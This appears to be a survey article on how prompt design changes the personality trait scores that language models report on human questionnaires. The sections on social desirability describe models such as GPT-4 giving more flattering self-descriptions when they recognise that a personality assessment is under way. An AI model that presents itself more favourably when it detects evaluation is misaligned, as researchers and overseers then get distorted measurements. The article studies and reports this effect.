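# How prompts change the personality traits that language models report: zero-shot, few-shot and role-based prompts

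## Personality questionnaires and the prompts that put them to a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since 2022 researchers have given these models personality questionnaires written for people, turned the answers into trait scores and compared them with human scores. The scores depend on the prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers. A model that rates itself as moderately outgoing when given only the question may rate itself as very outgoing when the prompt opens with "You are an extraverted person". Example answers before the question can also change the scores.

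Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this field in *Large language model psychometrics*. The field takes its name from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. They use "personality" to mean a regular pattern in a model's output, without claiming that the model has a mind with feelings. The term "stated trait" likewise refers only to the trait score that researchers compute from a model's own answers to a questionnaire.

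### Traits and the questionnaires that measure them

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. Psychologists distinguish traits from passing states, such as a bad mood. They place each person on a continuous scale for each trait instead of sorting people into types.

The dominant model of personality, the Big Five, has five traits. Openness covers curiosity and imagination. Conscientiousness is self-control and attention to detail, extraversion is sociability and energy, and agreeableness is kindness and willingness to cooperate. Neuroticism is proneness to anxiety, irritability and low mood. Psychologists arrived at the five largely by studying the words people use to describe themselves and one another. For instance, people who call someone hard-working also tend to call that person prepared and rarely call them messy, so psychologists group all three words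 under conscientiousness.

Studies of language models also often use HEXACO and the Short Dark Triad. HEXACO, which the psychologists Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton presented in 2004, has six traits. It adds honesty-humility (a tendency towards sincerity and fairness) to the Big Five and has emotionality in place of neuroticism. The Short Dark Triad measures three socially harmful traits: Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate others), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). It has 27 items, nine for each trait, according to *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025).

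An item is one statement or question in a questionnaire, such as "I am the life of the party". Questionnaires for the same traits differ greatly in length. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) uses both the 300-item IPIP-NEO, with 60 items for each Big Five trait, and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) builds a Machine Personality Inventory from the same public pool of items as the IPIP-NEO, in versions of 120 and about a thousand items. These items are written in the second person, addressed to the model ("You love to help others"). More recently, researchers have reworded Big Five questionnaires for language models. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) names two such versions, the BFI-LLM and the LMLPA.

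### From answers to a trait score

Most of these questionnaires use a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers, usually five, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some offer only two answers. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models a short form of the Eysenck questionnaire, which has 24 questions that the model must answer "True" or "False".

On a five-point scale the strongest agreement normally earns 5 points and the strongest disagreement 1. For a reverse-keyed item the points run the other way, because agreement with it indicates less of the trait. "You feel comfortable around people" counts towards extraversion, so "very accurate" scores 5. "You let things proceed at their own pace" counts against it in the Machine Personality Inventory, so "very accurate" scores 1. In general a reverse-keyed item turns an answer of x into 6 − x. The trait score is then the average over all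 the items for that trait:

Trait score = (sum of the item scores) ÷ (number of items)

Averaging the item scores for each trait puts traits with different numbers of items on the same scale from 1 to 5. The 44-item Big Five Inventory, for example, has ten items for openness and eight for extraversion (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2023, *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*).

Reverse-keyed items also reveal when a respondent agrees with everything. Suppose a trait has 24 items, 12 of them reverse-keyed, and the respondent picks "very accurate" every time. Twelve items score 5 and twelve score 1, so the mean is (12 × 5 + 12 × 1) ÷ 24 = 3, the middle of the scale, which looks like a moderate personality. But every item score lies 2 points from the mean, so the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 2, the largest value this scale allows. A respondent who answered "neither accurate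 nor inaccurate" every time would also have a mean of 3, but a standard deviation of 0. The mean alone does not distinguish these two respondents from each other or from a person who gives thoughtful, mixed answers.

This has happened with BART, an early language model. On the 120-item inventory, Jiang and colleagues recorded an openness score of 3.00 for BART with a standard deviation of 2.00, compared with human averages of 3.44 and 1.06. BART's extraversion score of 4.00 suggests a sociable character, but its standard deviation was 1.73, again the maximum possible for that mean, so three quarters of the items must have scored 5 and the rest 1. All five of BART's scores have this form, which means the model gave only extreme answers. Constant agreement is the simplest pattern that fits, though some mixtures of "very accurate" and "very inaccurate" would produce the same figures.

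### How a language model answers an item

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far, then adds one token to the text and repeats the calculation. A model therefore answers a questionnaire item by continuing a text in which an answer is likely to come next.

The program that runs the model can always choose the most probable next token, which makes the output repeatable, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable tokens more often. If a model gives the answers "3", "4" and "5" probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, it writes "4" on every run at temperature zero and on about half the runs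 at temperature one.

How a model responds to a questionnaire also depends on its training. Developers first train a base model to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Most then train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, often with human ratings of its output, to produce an instruction-tuned model. A base model may continue a questionnaire with another question or a discussion of questionnaires, while an instruction-tuned model will usually pick an option. Jiang and colleagues tested three models of each type and wrote separate prompts to get usable answers from them. For example, one prompt listed the options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", and another listed them in the opposite order. Differences between models in their results may therefore be partly due to differences between the prompts.

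Researchers use one of two methods, called readouts, to take an answer from the model. A text readout uses what the model writes, and a probability readout uses the probabilities of the answer options. With the PaLM models, Serapio-García and colleagues took the most probable option as the answer. They had no comparable access to the other models' probabilities, so they used software that restricted those models to writing one of the permitted options. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) kept the probabilities of all the options, which preserves information that a single answer loses. In the example above, the text readout at temperature zero gives 4, and the probability-weighted average is 3.9.

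Both readouts have drawbacks. A written answer may contain a refusal or an explanation where the researcher wanted a number. A probability readout can ignore much of what the model was likely to write. In most of the model families that Schwager and colleagues tested, between 10 and 15 percent of the probability fell on tokens that were not answer options, and for two of the Ministral models the share was above 30 percent. The researchers discarded this part and rescaled the rest to add up to one. They also point to earlier work in which the most probable first token disagreed with the answer the same model went on to write. Two studies can therefore give the same item to the same model and report different stated traits solely because they used different readouts.

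### The parts of a questionnaire prompt

A full questionnaire prompt has up to five parts. The wordings below come from the prompts that Jiang and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model:

- The role instruction assigns an identity: "You are an extraversive person."
- The task instruction explains what to do: "choose from the following options to identify how accurately this statement describes you."
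- The item is the statement itself: "You feel comfortable around people."
- The answer options run from "(A). Very Accurate" to "(E). Very Inaccurate".
- The response cue is an unfinished piece of text that invites an answer, in this case the single word "Answer:".

The order can vary, and a prompt can omit some parts. For BART the cue was a half-sentence, "I think the best description of myself is option", which makes a letter the natural next token. Serapio-García and colleagues divided their prompts slightly differently, with a role instruction, a short biography ("I work in an animal shelter") and a phrase such as "Thinking about the statement" before the item, and the answer scale after it. Some prompt wordings also recur across studies. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) uses the task instruction in the list as one of three templates for self-assessment tests,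 and a version of it is among the five task instructions that Schwager and colleagues compared.

The parts can also go in separate prompts. Many chat models accept a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the user's message. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) put the role in the system prompt and the questionnaire in the main one. A reader who sees only the questionnaire text can therefore misjudge the experiment. For example, the Eysenck prompt in *The Personality Trap* asks for answers "based on your honest assessment", which sounds like a question about the model itself, but the model had also been given a description of an invented person and told to respond as that person.

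A person who takes a personality test is separate from the questionnaire. For a language model, as Schwager and colleagues observe, the prompt contains the questionnaire and, when it assigns a role, also helps to create the respondent. Because the model conditions on the whole prompt, a researcher who changes the option labels from numbers to letters, meaning to alter only the questionnaire, may also alter the answers. A change in the answers caused by a change in the prompt that leaves its meaning the same is called a prompt artifact.

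### Zero-shot, few-shot and role-based prompts

Papers on this topic often use three terms for prompts. A zero-shot prompt gives the task and the question but no example answers. A few-shot prompt includes one or more example answers before the question. Many papers call a prompt with exactly one example "one-shot". A role-based prompt tells the model to answer as someone with a given trait, biography or name.

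An example answer consists of an item and a response to it. One task instruction in the comparison by Schwager and colleagues includes a sample question about whether the respondent enjoys other people's company, but the prompt is still zero-shot because no response follows. A list of answer options is not an example answer either. The examples in a few-shot prompt affect the next answer only because they are part of the text that the model continues. They do not train the model in the ordinary sense, because its internal parameters do not change.

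A questionnaire prompt is few-shot if it contains example answers and zero-shot if it doesn't. Either kind can also be role-based, meaning that it assigns the model a role, so there are four combinations. The sample prompts in this table are made up for illustration.

| | No example answers (zero-shot) | Example answers (few-shot) |
|---|---|---|
| No role | Rate how well "I am the life of the party" describes you, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Answer: | Rate how well each statement describes you, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "I like to plan ahead": 4. "I worry a lot": 2. "I am the life of the party": |
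| Role assigned | You are an extraverted person. Rate how well "I am the life of the party" describes you, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Answer: | You are an extraverted person. Rate how well each statement describes you, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "I like to plan ahead": 4. "I worry a lot": 2. "I am the life of the party": |

Published papers often use the names more loosely. Jiang and colleagues describe "You are a/an X person" as zero-shot prompting, and Serapio-García and colleagues say the same of prompts that contain a whole biography. Both are right in the sense that the prompts contain no example answers. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) list role prompting as a zero-shot technique in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of 58 text prompting techniques, though they note that some techniques could fit several of their categories. This loose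 usage is harmless for most tasks, but for personality it hides the most important fact about the prompt, since "zero-shot" can describe both a question about the model itself and an instruction to play an extravert.

Some prompts are borderline cases between role and no role. One in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) tells the model to answer "as the current AI model from your usual stable tendencies", forbids role-play, and allows "N/A" where an item has no sensible meaning for an AI. It belongs in the no-role row because it names what the model already is and adds no character, but it isn't neutral, since it presupposes that the model has stable tendencies to report.

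### Eliciting, inducing and judging

Researchers may use a questionnaire to elicit a trait, which means asking for one the model is supposed to have already, or to induce a trait, which means making the model show a chosen one. The form of the prompt alone does not determine which purpose they have. Eliciting traits with no role in the prompt gives the model's default profile. Serapio-García and colleagues argue that few-shot prompts are unsuitable for measuring a model's default tendencies because the examples bias the answers.

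Inducing a trait almost always involves a role. The simplest method names the trait, while more elaborate ones, such as the Personality Prompting method of Jiang and colleagues, have a model write a fuller portrait first. Roles can also be used to get varied answers from a single model. Serapio-García and colleagues used biographies for this purpose, with lines such as "I like to remodel homes", which name no trait, because the usual statistical checks on a questionnaire need variation. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* used personas that specified high, medium or low levels of each Big Five trait, also to get variety, but in the language of the answers.

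In a separate line of research, the model judges the personality of a human writer instead of describing itself. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?*, gave ChatGPT essays by psychology students and asked whether each student was low or high in each Big Five trait. Derner and colleagues did something similar with 620 letters by 155 Czech speakers. Both studies used zero-shot prompts, and Ji and colleagues also used a one-shot prompt, which included another person's text and its correct trait levels as an example.

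The prompts have the same names in both tasks, but their results mean different things. A judging task has an answer key, which is the scores the writers got when they filled in a questionnaire themselves. On the student essays, ChatGPT agreed with that key 57.4 percent of the time with the zero-shot prompt and 58.2 percent with the one-shot prompt. Those figures measure how well it recognised other people's traits, not which traits it reports for itself. When a model answers a questionnaire about itself, there is no key, so an example answer cannot make it more accurate in the same way and can only show it a format or suggest a personality.

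*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) combines the two arrangements. The model receives a real person's writing and fills in a questionnaire on their behalf, and the researchers turn its answers into trait scores for that person. This resembles a role-based self-report, but it is used to assess the person, so the model's default way of answering becomes a possible source of error. Dregger and colleagues instead developed a questionnaire with which users rate the personality they perceive in a chatbot. These ratings can differ from the chatbot's self-reported traits, just as friends may disagree with a person's view of themselves.

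### Reliability and validity

Psychologists require two things of a test before they trust its scores. The first is reliability, the degree to which the test gives consistent results across items, occasions and equivalent versions. If a questionnaire measures extraversion reliably, people who agree that they love parties will also tend to agree that they make friends easily. A statistic called Cronbach's alpha summarises this agreement between items. With a reliable questionnaire, people will also get similar scores a month later and on a version with slightly different wording.

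Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Researchers cannot establish it with a single number, so they collect several kinds of evidence. Scores should agree with those from another test of the same trait. They should be less closely related to scores for different traits, so that a test of extraversion is not in fact measuring agreeableness. They should also be related to things outside the test, including the respondent's behavior, in the way that theory predicts.

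A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough. A model that picks "very accurate" for every item scores exactly 3 every time it takes the questionnaire, which makes it more consistent between occasions than any human respondent. However, its answers to normal and reverse-keyed items contradict each other, and its score reflects how many items of each kind the questionnaire contains.

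## Zero-shot prompts: asking the model about itself with no examples

The most direct way to measure the traits a model reports is to show it a questionnaire item and an answer scale, then ask how well the item describes the model. In the strict zero-shot case, the prompt contains no example answer and assigns no role, and the resulting scores make up the model's default profile. Many published prompts add something to the bare question, so their scores don't necessarily reflect the model's own personality, even when the researcher supplies no character.

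### Which prompts fit the strict definition

Jiang and colleagues' template for the Machine Personality Inventory begins "Given a statement of you". It fits the definition because "you" refers to whatever is answering, which the prompt does not describe further. Using it means assuming that a statement about human life can accurately describe a language model, and the template has no option for "does not apply".

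A prompt that begins "Assume you are an LLM agent with a distinct personality" is harder to classify. "LLM agent" only describes what the model already is, but the word "distinct" may push scores away from 3, the middle of the scale. Since the prompt names no trait, it cannot explain why a score moves up instead of down, so it is best treated as a weak role.

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave 11 Russian-language questionnaires to 22 models with a prompt that begins, in translation, "You are a human taking a psychological questionnaire". They chose this wording, without looking at trait scores, because it produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. The prompt still assigns the model a role, though a very general one, so the scores describe the person a model portrays when the prompt gives no details about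 that person.

The number of items in the prompt also matters. If a prompt contains ten items, the model writes ten answers, and each answer after the first depends partly on the earlier ones, so only the first is strictly zero-shot. Jiang and colleagues asked one item at a time, while Fedorinina and colleagues put a whole questionnaire in each prompt.

Chat applications can also add text that the researcher never sees. In a second experiment, Fedorinina and colleagues asked 15 people to fill in the questionnaires and then paste each one into a new chat with the chatbot they used most. These applications have memory functions, so details from earlier conversations may have reached the model. Across 40 scales, each person's scores correlated with their chatbot's at between 0.44 and 0.88, and the researchers suggest that the models partly align with their users. This is weak evidence, because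 some scales produce high scores and others low scores for almost everyone, so a chatbot with one fixed, typical profile would correlate with most people too. Comparing each person with other people's chatbots would help to settle this, but the study does not report such a comparison.

### GPT-3 and the HEXACO questionnaire

*Who is GPT-3?* (Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg, 2022) describes an early experiment that stayed close to strict zero-shot prompting. It tested DaVinci, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-3, on the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire, which has ten items for each trait. Each prompt contained the instructions, the answer scale, a single item and the cue "Response:". The researchers varied the temperature from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, collecting 100 responses to each item at every temperature above zero and one at zero, where the output does not vary. They excluded 1.73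 percent of the responses, mostly because the model had written a sentence instead of a number.

The table compares GPT-3's mean scores across all temperatures with the human means that Miotto and colleagues took from earlier research on college students and adults in the community.

| Trait | GPT-3 | College men | College women | Community men | Community women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 3.75 | 3.04 | 3.30 | 3.76 | 3.98 |
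| Emotionality | 3.05 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.87 | 3.37 |
| Extraversion | 3.51 | 3.47 | 3.49 | 3.26 | 3.32 |
| Agreeableness | 3.18 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 3.23 | 3.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.54 | 3.31 | 3.58 | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Openness | 3.59 | 3.51 | 3.54 | 3.62 | 3.59 |

Five of GPT-3's six means fall within the range of the four human means, and the sixth, for extraversion, is only 0.02 above it. The researchers conclude that GPT-3 scores similarly to people. The similarity is real but easy to achieve, since human averages lie near the middle of the scale and many different patterns of answers produce an average there. The standard deviations don't help show whether GPT-3 answers like people, because the human figures (0.49 to 0.71) measure differences between individuals, while GPT-3's (0.13 to 0.17) measure differences between repeated runs of one model. GPT-3's low figures show that its averages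 hardly changed between runs, but not whether its answers to the ten items for a trait agreed with one another.

Miotto and colleagues also asked GPT-3 for its age and gender, in separate prompts. Its answers for age ranged from 13 to 75 and averaged 27.5, and about 67 percent of its answers for gender were female. These answers and the trait scores do not describe one consistent person. In the human samples, women score well above men on emotionality, yet GPT-3's mean of 3.05 is closer to the men's. The researchers say its high honesty-humility score resembles the female data, but the score is within 0.01 of the mean for community men. Each prompt started a new session, so nothing linked a "female" answer to the answers about emotions.

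Temperature changed the demographic answers a lot. At temperature zero, GPT-3 gave its age as 33 and its gender as female. At a temperature of one, the average age was 25.6, and only 60 percent of the gender answers were female. The average age of 27.5 therefore depends on the temperatures the researchers chose, and more runs at low temperatures would have raised it. The trait scores changed much less. Between temperatures zero and one, agreeableness rose from 3.10 to 3.28 and conscientiousness from 3.50 to 3.59, while emotionality fell from 3.10 to 3.06. The effect of temperature was statistically significant for every trait except honesty-humility, but it was small compared with the differences between people.

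Later studies differ on how much temperature matters. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) tested six models and found that neuroticism and extraversion scores were sensitive to temperature. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* tested three OpenAI models and found that temperature affected the spread of the scores but left the averages largely unchanged.

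Miotto and colleagues then tested whether GPT-3's traits correlate with each other as they do in people, and found no consistent match. People who score high on honesty-humility also tend to be agreeable, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.25 in the two human samples, but the correlation for GPT-3 was 0.01. Honesty-humility and conscientiousness have a weak positive correlation in people, whereas GPT-3's was −0.13. The correlation between extraversion and conscientiousness was similar, at 0.15 for GPT-3 and 0.10 and 0.13 for people.

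The correlations found in humans are probably missing mostly because of the study's design. A person brings the same character to all 60 items, but GPT-3 received each item in a separate prompt, so one answer could not influence another. Only the temperature setting connected particular responses to different items, so any correlation between traits would have to come from temperature or chance. The figures fit this explanation fairly well. Extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness all rose with temperature, and each pair of these traits has a small positive correlation, between 0.10 and 0.15. The missing human correlations are therefore poor evidence about GPT-3's personality, because this procedure could hardly have produced them. In the same study, the researchers kept GPT-3's earlier answers in the prompt for a questionnaire about values, which made that prompt few-shot.

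### The Machine Personality Inventory and its consistency test

Jiang and colleagues also asked each item separately, but they measured variation between items. They ran their six models at temperature zero on the 120-item version of the inventory and calculated the standard deviation across the items for each trait. They reasoned that a model with a stable personality should respond similarly to all the items for a trait, after reverse-scoring where needed, so a low standard deviation would be a sign of a stable trait. For comparison, they calculated the same figures for each of 619,150 people who had taken the human version, and averaged them.

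The table gives the mean for each trait, with the standard deviation in brackets. The first three models are base models, and the next three are instruction-tuned.

| Trait | BART | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-NeoX 20B | T0++ 11B | Alpaca 7B | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.00 (2.00) | 4.04 (1.49) | 2.71 (1.24) | 4.00 (0.95) | 3.58 (1.08) | 3.50 (1.76) | 3.44 (1.06) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.83 (1.99) | 2.46 (1.41) | 3.09 (1.56) | 4.33 (0.47) | 3.75 (0.97) | 3.83 (1.52) | 3.60 (0.99) |
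| Extraversion | 4.00 (1.73) | 3.58 (1.41) | 3.29 (1.14) | 3.83 (1.05) | 4.00 (1.00) | 4.00 (1.53) | 3.41 (1.03) |
| Agreeableness | 2.17 (1.82) | 2.33 (1.46) | 2.92 (1.27) | 4.39 (1.01) | 3.50 (0.87) | 3.58 (1.22) | 3.66 (1.02) |
| Neuroticism | 3.83 (1.82) | 3.00 (1.58) | 3.25 (1.45) | 1.57 (0.73) | 2.75 (0.88) | 3.12 (1.69) | 2.80 (1.03) |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that Alpaca and GPT-3.5 reach human-level consistency on all five traits. The human standard deviations are all close to 1.0. The conclusion is correct for Alpaca, whose standard deviations run from 0.87 to 1.08, but GPT-3.5's range of 1.22 to 1.76 contradicts it. The researchers count GPT-Neo, a much smaller base model, among the models without a stable personality, even though its standard deviation is lower than GPT-3.5's on every trait except agreeableness.

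GPT-3.5's figures also show what kind of answers it gave. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest standard deviation possible for a mean of m is:

Largest standard deviation = √((m − 1) × (5 − m))

A respondent reaches the maximum standard deviation for a given mean by scoring only 1s and 5s. For GPT-3.5's openness mean of 3.50, the maximum is 1.94, and the actual standard deviation is 1.76, or 91 percent of it. Conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism are between 84 and 88 percent of their maximums, while agreeableness is clearly lower, at 64 percent. GPT-3.5 must often have scored 5 on one item and 1 on another for the same trait. Its average openness is almost the same as the human average, but it comes from averaging very high and very low scores.

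BART is the extreme case, with an openness result that matches a respondent who agrees with everything. Each trait has 24 items, and BART's means require 12 scores of 5 for openness, 11 for conscientiousness, 18 for extraversion, 7 for agreeableness and 17 for neuroticism. If BART agreed with every item, these must also be the numbers of normally keyed items in the inventory, which anyone can check against the scoring key. BART's apparent sociability and anxiety would then result from how the questionnaire's items are keyed.

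Jiang and colleagues anticipated this problem and do not count constant agreement as a sign of personality. They also say a clear trait needs both a mean well away from 3 and a low standard deviation. T0++ comes closest, with a conscientiousness score of 4.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. GPT-3.5's openness does not meet these criteria.

### Classifying the answer instead of asking for it

In the experiments above, a model chooses or writes an option. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, instead used zero-shot classification. Here "zero-shot" means that the model sorts text into categories without labelled examples of those categories. The method uses models that can judge entailment, or whether one piece of text follows from another. The researchers gave a model an item and the possible answers, such as "agree strongly" and "disagree strongly", and it returned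 a probability of entailment for each answer. They then combined the probabilities into trait scores using the questionnaire's usual scoring rules.

This readout avoids some of the difficulties of generated answers because the program draws no tokens at random and the model cannot refuse. Pellert and colleagues left out GPT-3, GPT-4 and ChatGPT because the output of such models varies from run to run and depends on the order of examples in the prompt. They also objected that the companies behind these models could filter the output without telling anyone. The classifiers had no information about the order of the answers on the scale, yet in the distributions the researchers examined, the probabilities were not concentrated at both ends at once. The researchers took this as a first sign of consistency.

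On the 44-item Big Five Inventory, all six English-language classifiers scored high on agreeableness and extraversion and low on neuroticism, but they differed more on openness and conscientiousness. Three models tested on a German version differed more from one another, and the multilingual model XLMRoBERTa scored higher on agreeableness in English than in German. On a questionnaire about four socially harmful traits (the Short Dark Triad's three plus sadism), most models scored between 2 and 3 out of 5, though BART and one other model scored high on narcissism.

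Jiang and colleagues also tested BART, which scored 2.17 for agreeableness and 3.83 for neuroticism. The two studies therefore give roughly opposite profiles for models with the same name and design. They used different questionnaires, and the classifier had additional training for its task. But the difference in how they obtained answers from the model probably explains much of the gap, because a model that agrees with everything it reads may still be able to judge how two sentences are related. The classifier method's weakness as a measure of personality is that the model only judges how an item and an answer are related, and the answer need not be about the model.

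### The default profile of newer models

Newer chat models give clearer default profiles than GPT-3 or BART, mostly flattering ones. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* tested three OpenAI models on the Big Five Inventory, 20 times each. The table compares the models' mean scores with human norms and gives the standard deviation between people in brackets.

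| Trait | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

GPT-5's self-reported conscientiousness is about 1.6 human standard deviations above the human mean, and its openness and emotional stability are each about 1.1 above. The exception is extraversion, which is close to average for both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5-turbo described itself as more outgoing than the average person.

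Other models show a similar pattern, but the scores depend on the questionnaire. In *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025) tested two GPT-4 models and three of Meta's small Llama 3 models on five questionnaires. To reduce the chance of testing the models on items they had memorised, the researchers had GPT-4o reword the items, used a separate program to check that the meaning was similar, and presented them in random order in batches of ten. Agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness were generally high. Neuroticism was low on average, but in four of the five models it varied more between questionnaires than any other trait did. Llama 3.1 came out as slightly anxious on the reworded Big Five Inventory, with a neuroticism score of 3.4, but very calm on a reworded 20-item questionnaire, with a score of 1.6.

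Models scored less favorably with the "human" prompt used by Fedorinina and colleagues. Almost all of the 22 models, which included GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, scored high on neuroticism on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, a questionnaire with two answer options. Scores on the Big Five questionnaire were very stable between runs and temperatures, but depression and anxiety scores were much less stable. When asked to explain their answers, the models often described an average or balanced person. These explanations may not reflect how the models produced their answers, but if they are roughly right, the neuroticism scores describe the models' representation of a typical human. The language and the choice of questionnaire could also have contributed to the scores, and the study does not separate their effects from that of the human role.

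### Flattering answers and the number of items in the prompt

People tend to describe themselves too favorably in questionnaires, which psychologists call social desirability bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) lists several scales that test for it with statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Since few people can truthfully agree with many statements like this, a high score suggests that a respondent is trying to look good.

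Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested for the same bias in another way. They divided a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches and varied the number of items in each batch from 1 to 20. Every batch began a new session, so a model never saw items from earlier batches. If the default profile were a fixed property of the model, the batch size should not matter. For GPT-4 it mattered a great deal:

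| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

When the prompt contained 20 items instead of one, all five of GPT-4's scores moved in the direction that people generally consider desirable, by an average of 0.82 points, or 1.20 human standard deviations. GPT-4 went from looking like a fairly average person to appearing organised, kind and calm.

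The researchers compared eight models, using 1 and 10 items per prompt and 30 trials for each. Every model shifted in the flattering direction. The average change was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.48 for GPT-3.5. It was smaller for an older OpenAI model (0.37), Google's PaLM 2 (0.36), Claude 3 Haiku (0.29) and Llama 2 (0.18). The paper dates all the experiments to August to December 2023, but this cannot be right for Claude 3 and Llama 3, which came out in 2024. The error does not affect the comparison between batch sizes.

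Salecha and colleagues argue that models change their answers when the prompt makes it clear that someone is assessing their personality. Two further tests support this. When shown five random survey items and asked where they came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for PaLM 2 and 45 percent for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey and giving it only one item had about the same effect as showing it five items at once.

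The single-item test also shows that consistency with previous answers cannot be the whole cause, though it may add to the effect. In a batch of 20 items, a model could give one favorable answer by chance and then continue in the same style, because its own answers are now part of the text. With only one item, there are no earlier answers to continue, yet the scores still shifted.

Salecha and colleagues checked several other explanations:

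- **Memorised items.** Paraphrased items produced similar levels of bias.
- **The order of the items.** Three ways of ordering them made little difference.
- **Randomness in the output.** The bias appeared at temperatures from 0.0 to 1.2.
- **A tendency to agree.** When the researchers reworded every item so that agreement lowered the trait score, GPT-4's average change fell from about 0.8 points to just under 0.4. When agreement raised the score on every item, the change was 0.76.

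The last result deserves more weight than the paper gives it. It shows, as the paper notes, that simple agreement does not explain the whole shift, but it also shows that about half of the shift depends on how the items are worded. The fully reversed items used negations, which can make an item harder to interpret, so they may have weakened the bias for reasons unrelated to agreement.

It is also unclear which batch size, if either, gives the model's true default profile. Psychologists can treat a person's flattering answers as departures from what that person privately believes, but GPT-4's single-item scores are not obviously more accurate than its scores in larger batches. Four of the five single-item scores are within 0.4 points of the middle of the scale, which could mean a moderate personality or just a cautious response to an isolated question.

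### Self-presentation or training

Several researchers treat the flattering profile as self-presentation. *The Personality Trap* cites Salecha and colleagues as evidence that questionnaires partly measure socially desirable responding instead of stable traits. In their review, Ye and colleagues similarly report that language models avoid endorsing less respectable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly in a questionnaire, but express the same values when answering indirect questions set in a context.

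Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how far models can go in this direction. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic a Big Five questionnaire under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to make the best possible impression. For each trait they calculated:

Effect size = (average change between the two instructions) ÷ (standard deviation of the changes)

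The researchers reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive result always means a more flattering score. With ordinary Likert items, the effect was positive and statistically significant in all 45 combinations of model and trait. They then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs, each matching two statements that described different traits but were almost equally desirable, and the model had to choose the more accurate one. Only 4 of the 45 effects remained significant, because a model can no longer get a more flattering score by agreeing with every desirable statement.

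Every prompt also assigned one of 50 invented personalities, so these results do not describe default profiles. Okada and colleagues chose this design because an invented personality has known trait levels, which let them check whether a questionnaire recovered those levels. A default profile has no known correct scores, which matters for every experiment in this section. If a new format makes the profile less flattering, the format may have removed a bias, or it may have pushed all the scores towards the middle.

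Alternatively, the profile may reflect training. Developers train chat models to be helpful, careful and polite, so a model that describes itself as agreeable and calm may be accurately describing how it usually writes. Okada and colleagues themselves call the favorable bias unsurprising for this reason. Fedorinina and colleagues found that 18 of the 22 models had raised scores on the Eysenck inventory's Lie Scale, which detects people who present themselves as implausibly virtuous. Such scores would cast doubt on a person's other answers, but the researchers interpret them here as an effect of the training that makes models safe and considerate.

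Some evidence supports this view. Jiang and colleagues found that their three instruction-tuned models scored between 3.50 and 4.39 for agreeableness, while their three base models scored between 2.17 and 2.92. Conscientiousness showed a similar gap. However, the base models were older or less capable, and some received different prompts. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also found that instruction-tuned models have more stable and coherent trait profiles. But the classifiers tested by Pellert and colleagues, which were not chat assistants, also came out as agreeable and emotionally stable, so training as an assistant cannot be the only source of such a profile.

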